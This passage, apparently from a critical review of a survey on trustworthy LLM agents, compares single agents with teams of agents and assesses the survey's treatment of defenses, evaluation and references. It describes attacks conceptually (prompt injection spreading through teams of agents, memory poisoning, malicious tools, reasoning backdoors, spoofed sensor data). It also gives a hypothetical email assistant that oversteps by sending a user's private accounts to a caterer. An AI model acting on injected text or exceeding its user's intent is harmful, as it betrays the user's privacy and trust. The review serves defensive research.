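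INFA-GUARD's replacements suit teams whose agents all do the same job. The copy includes the chosen agent's role, memory and tools, so in the email assistant, INFA-GUARD could replace the searching agent with a second drafting agent. This would stop the attack but leave no agent to search the documents.

### Whether a team is worth the risk

The simplest way to stop attacks from spreading between agents is to use only one. The survey's introduction gives a reason to use several, though controlled comparisons don't support it as a general rule. The introduction ranks multi-agent systems above single agents, and single agents above plain language models, and says research and industry practice have validated this order.

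*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using the same tools and prompts throughout and matching the total number of steps. On financial research, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because its agents could investigate different sources at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70% in relative terms.

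The planning failures happened because the teams used up steps on messages that didn't help. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

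Many earlier comparisons favored teams by giving them more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalyzed nine studies to correct for this. In one of them, a single answer from one model was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among five separate answers 74.7%. The debate began with five such answers, so voting on them without debating would have been more accurate. Across the studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with several sampled answers instead.

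Other recent work mostly agrees. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat teams on multi-step reasoning questions when both could use the same number of thinking tokens. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent has trouble using all the information it is given. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) found that a team with two to three times as much computation as a single agent only tied with it.

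*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found the opposite on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. With similar computation, debate beat voting by 1.3 percentage points, and mixture-of-agents, in which models build on each other's answers, beat it by 2.7. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried both methods on the same benchmark with one open-weight model, and neither beat voting. Using several different models may explain part of the advantage of mixture-of-agents.

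Teams of agents are therefore most useful for work that divides into independent parts, like the financial research. A second agent might do little to help the email assistant, which searches and then drafts, while giving attackers another way in.

### Environments

The survey groups research on environments by field of use, so very different problems appear side by side. Hudson, for example, checks a self-driving system's perception data for signs of attack. Under "network", the survey discusses agents that can hack websites by themselves, in which case the agent is the threat. The social media examples include agents that detect fake news. A reader who wants to protect an agent from a hostile environment has to pick out the relevant papers from each field.

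The first robotics example is a module that blocks unsafe actions. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, express safety rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen before, after or until something else. The module works in five steps:

1. A person writes the rules in English.
2. A language model translates each rule into a logical formula, and an expert checks it.
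3. A program combines the formulas into an automaton, which keeps track of what the robot has done and what the rules still allow or require.
4. Before each action, the program checks whether the action would break a rule, and blocks it if so.
5. A language model explains the problem to the robot's planning model, which tries again.

In one example, a robot has to deliver a book to a shelf, but must turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book. The formula for this rule is ¬grabbed(book) W on(coffee machine), where ¬ means "not" and W means the first condition must hold until the second becomes true. When the planning model generated a step to pick up the book too early, the module blocked it, and the robot went to the coffee machine first.

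Rules can also require actions. Another rule required the robot to visit the television after shelving the book: G(on(book, shelf) → F at(television)), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". The planning model tried to finish as soon as the book was on the shelf, but the module blocked it because the robot had not yet visited the television.

Yang and colleagues tested the module on a Spot robot with two tasks and up to ten rules. With the module, the robot completed 98% of its runs and never broke a rule. When the rules were only included in the planning model's instructions, it also completed 98% but broke at least one rule in 66% of runs, and in every run with more than five rules.

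In simulated household tasks, the module kept the robot safe in every run when the expert had checked the formulas, and in 94% of runs without the check. Skipping the check also reduced the share of completed tasks from 98% to 88%, because some mistranslated rules blocked actions that should have been allowed. Like GuardAgent, the module enforces the rules with a program, so the planning model can't override them.

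Yu and colleagues criticize research for often treating the environment as a "static backdrop" and concentrating on improving the agent's actions. They note that an attacker could subtly alter the feedback an agent receives and so lead it to an unsafe decision. For example, the robot module's guarantee depends on having accurate information about the room, which in simulation came directly from the simulator. If a false sensor reading showed that the coffee machine was on, the module would let the robot pick up the book. Hudson deals with attacks on perception, but most of the survey's other examples do not.

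### Users

The survey's short discussion of users is mainly about how people adjust their trust in an agent as they watch it work, a question Yu and colleagues consider neglected. They add that personalization can make people use an agent more but also makes manipulation easier.

Their proposals include letting users change their trust thresholds during an interaction, designing agents that explain their decisions, and having supervisor agents monitor what other agents tell the user. They don't specify how any of these would work or cite tests of them.

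This leaves out how a user's judgment can fail. Someone who has approved a hundred good drafts from the email assistant may approve the next without noticing that the recipient is a stranger, while someone who has seen one bad mistake may reread everything and gain little from the assistant. A well-calibrated user relies on the agent when it is likely to be right and checks it when it is not. Researchers could measure this by counting how often people accept harmful actions and reject sound ones, but the survey proposes no such measure.

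The survey also has no category for attacks that work through the user's trust. A hidden instruction in an email might cause the assistant to make a dangerous action seem routine when it asks the user for permission. Explanations may not help, because the same misled model would write them. A supervisor agent might catch the problem, unless the email misled it too.

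## How the survey was received and where it falls short

### Teaching and later surveys

Nobody seems to have published a detailed independent review of *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents*. The best evidence of its reception is a reading list and how later surveys treat the paper.

The list, titled *List of Papers*, comes from CISPA, a German research center for information security. It has 29 papers on 11 topics, and the survey comes first, under "Defining Trust in AI". The compiler evidently thought it a good starting point, although the survey defines trustworthiness in an appendix. The other topics don't follow the survey's six modules. Long-term memory has its own topic, but interpretability, the monitoring of agents in use and the effects of agents on society have no module in the survey. The list also includes Hua and colleagues' TrustAgent, so students will find the same name used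 for that work and for the survey's framework.

There is little sign that anyone has adopted the survey's six modules, which would be better evidence of its influence than citations are. Sun and colleagues cite and discuss the survey but sort attacks into three classes of their own. *LLM agents security duality* sorts threats by their source instead. Deng and colleagues' four knowledge gaps have lasted better, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* still uses them.

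A similar list of agent components in a later paper is weak evidence that the survey influenced it. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling et al., 2026) describes agents as software that plans, uses tools, keeps a memory and acts on its surroundings. (Its co-author Shengcheng Yu did not work on the survey.) Most of these parts correspond to the survey's modules, but Gan and colleagues had already discussed division by module in 2024.

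### The charge that breadth makes it shallow

The most direct criticism comes from Sun and colleagues, who in February 2026 named the survey as one of two that tried to bring together single agents and multi-agent systems. They objected that it prioritizes trustworthiness in general, including fairness and ethics, which "tends to dilute the technical depth of security engineering".

Sun and colleagues soften their criticism in the August version of their survey. They acknowledge that Yu and colleagues cover threats, defenses and evaluation for both kinds of system, and say only that the two surveys have different priorities. But their comparison table still includes the February comment, word for word, that Yu and colleagues' survey emphasizes ethics and fairness and that its broad scope dilutes its technical depth.

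This may not mean that Sun and colleagues changed their minds. They toned down many claims in August, including some about their own work. For example, they changed "first" to "an" in their promise of an in-depth comparison of security benchmarks for agents. They also updated the years of three other surveys in the table without changing the comments beside them. They may still hold the original view, or they may have forgotten to revise the comment on Yu's survey.

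The criticism is wrong about fairness. Yu and colleagues give fairness one paragraph in the appendix and little else. There they suggest remedies such as using game theory to schedule access to shared resources, but cite no research on them. Ethics gets even less space, so neither topic could have crowded out much discussion of security.

The complaint about depth is fairer, but the lack of depth is more likely due to the survey's short length. The KDD version covers six modules, along with their attacks, defenses and tests, in eleven pages. By comparison, the preprint of *LLM agents security duality* is 73 pages long.

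Sun and colleagues also treat attacks more systematically, rating each one as low, medium or high for autonomy, persistence and propagation. Agent Smith is high on all three. EIA, an attack that hides instructions in web pages to obtain private data, is high for autonomy but low for the other two. Someone running a team of agents can use these ratings to find the attacks most likely to spread. Yu and colleagues provide no similar ratings, though Sun's tables of attacks and defenses also omit measured success rates.

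Comparison tables in surveys need some caution because authors use them to show why the field needs another survey. In their tables, Yu's group credits Gan and colleagues with covering evaluation, while Sun's group says the same work lacks systematic evaluation frameworks.

### Missing defenses and thin coverage of evaluation

The survey misses relevant defenses, which is a stronger reason to doubt its depth. Yu and colleagues call defenses for tools scarce and name two. Sun and colleagues list two others that had appeared at security conferences before the survey came out in March 2025, but Yu and colleagues cite neither.

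One is IsolateGPT, presented in February 2025, which keeps third-party applications apart and makes them communicate through a central hub. A malicious calendar application, for instance, couldn't read the email application's stored data. The other is AirGapAgent, from 2024, which gives an agent only the information its task requires. An email assistant confirming a menu would receive the menu and the date but not the user's bank statements, so a hidden instruction couldn't make it reveal them.

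Both systems limit the damage that a deceived agent can do, as CaMeL later did. This approach doesn't obviously fit any of the survey's families of defenses for the model (training, filters and checks by other agents).

Evaluation, the third kind of work the survey covers, is also uneven. Yu and colleagues divide benchmarks for the model into general ones and ones for a particular attack or field, and evaluations for tools into fixed sets of test questions and simulations in which the agent can act. But they found no systematic way to evaluate memory, and no research devoted strictly to evaluating the trustworthiness of interactions between agents.

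For memory, Yu et al. list the measures that individual papers use. Some of these papers measure retrieval separately from the attack success rate, because a poisoning attack works only if the system retrieves the planted text and then acts on it. If the email assistant retrieves the text in 80% of attempts and acts on it in half of those, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. A defense could reduce that to 20% by halving either number. The overall rate wouldn't show which one had changed, so a developer wouldn't know whether to work next on the document store or the model.

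Yu and colleagues identified a real gap in research on interactions between agents, but their account of it is now out of date because researchers have begun to fill it. The August bibliography of Sun and colleagues includes two 2026 benchmarks for attacks on multi-agent systems, TAMAS and ACIArena, the second of which focuses on injections that cascade through a system.

Yu and colleagues' warning about tool providers has also held up. They pointed out that an attacker could offer a tool that has a harmless description but does something malicious when an agent runs it. Sun and colleagues now list attacks and benchmarks for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. Yu and colleagues don't discuss MCP.

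### Errors in the references

The arXiv version of the survey contains several references that don't match the claims attached to them:

- Yu and colleagues credit "ASB" with two ways of detecting compromised text in memory, but give the reference number of Agent-SafetyBench, a different benchmark. ASB is Agent Security Bench, which Yongfeng Zhang, one of the survey's authors, helped to write. The survey cites it correctly elsewhere.
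- They use one paper to support two findings, that agents can hack websites and that they can exploit publicly known software flaws. The paper's title mentions only the hacking of websites.
- For a system that teaches agents human values through learned rules, they cite a paper on personality and "linguistic alignment", which is the tendency of speakers to adopt each other's language.
- For a method of personalizing agents with models of human beliefs, they cite a paper on "ontology alignment", which means matching the concepts in different formal vocabularies.

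The word "alignment" in the last two titles may explain those mistakes, since neither paper uses it to mean making a model follow human values.

The survey's use of a paper on an attack called BLAST is more serious because it affects the classification. BLAST is the survey's only named example of a backdoor that corrupts an agent's reasoning while leaving its final output unchanged. But according to the paper's title, BLAST attacks systems based on deep reinforcement learning, whose agents learn by trial and error and aren't LLM agents. The paper from which Yu and colleagues took the category has a better example, Thought-Attack, which Sun and colleagues list as manipulating intermediate reasoning behind a harmless-looking output.

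BLAST is also one of two papers the survey cites for its claim that an attack can spread from one agent's model to others. The other, Agent Smith, does support the claim.

The duplicate references could also easily lead readers to mistake one study for two. The survey discusses AgentDojo by name in its section on the model, then describes it as work by Debenedetti and colleagues in its section on networks, with a different reference number.

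A February survey by Sun and colleagues contains a similar error. It cites one paper for both AutoGPT and AutoGen, although the paper is about a third agent system, AutoAgent. It is safer to check the original paper before repeating a claim from either survey.

### Harm without an attacker

The survey's largest omission is harm from an agent that nobody has attacked. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to persuade a caterer to lower the price, and the assistant attaches the user's complete household accounts to prove that money is tight. The assistant has pursued the user's goal in a way the user would never have approved, even though all the documents are genuine and contain no hidden instructions.

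Yu and colleagues organize threats as kinds of attack, so they have no category for a model that acquires an unwanted goal during ordinary training or finds a harmful shortcut to a good goal. They mention misalignment of the model only as something an attacker causes, for example by fine-tuning it.

The problem does appear in some of the research the survey cites. Nobody attacked the robot in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but it still often broke safety rules that were only in its instructions. The survey also lists ToolEmu, which uses one language model to simulate an agent's tools and another to judge the risks. Sun and colleagues say ToolEmu focuses on underspecification, meaning instructions that leave out something important. The survey therefore includes a test for this kind of harm but doesn't explain its causes.

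*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su et al., June 2025) deals more directly with the risks of autonomy. According to Sun and colleagues, it concentrates on these risks and on intrinsic failures. They also cite it for R2A2, a design in which an agent simulates the hazards of a plan before committing to it.

R2A2 uses a constrained Markov decision process, a method of choosing actions for the highest expected reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit:

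maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the total reward, C is the total cost, which here means harm, and d is the limit on C. Suppose sending the accounts immediately has an expected reward of 10 and an expected harm of 1, while asking the user first has a reward of 9 and a harm of 0.1. An agent that considers only reward will send them, but one with a harm limit of 0.5 will ask first. The calculation depends on the agent recognizing the harm. If its simulation treats the accounts as ordinary attachments, the agent will estimate the harm of sending them as zero.

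Some of the defenses in the survey could also help, depending on what they check. StruQ looks for commands in the wrong part of the input, so it would do nothing here. GuardAgent checks the action whatever the reason for it, so it could block the email if a developer had written a rule against sending financial records to outsiders. The survey doesn't separate defenses that check inputs from those that check actions, so it doesn't show readers which ones still work when there is no attacker.

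The survey's subtitle is "threats and countermeasures", and its abstract gives its scope as attacks, defenses and ways of evaluating them. Given that aim, leaving out unprompted harm is reasonable for a short paper. But Yu and colleagues define safety to include protection against system failures as well as adversaries. A student who finds the survey under "Defining Trust in AI" will get a definition that covers cases like the household accounts, but a list of threats that leaves them out.
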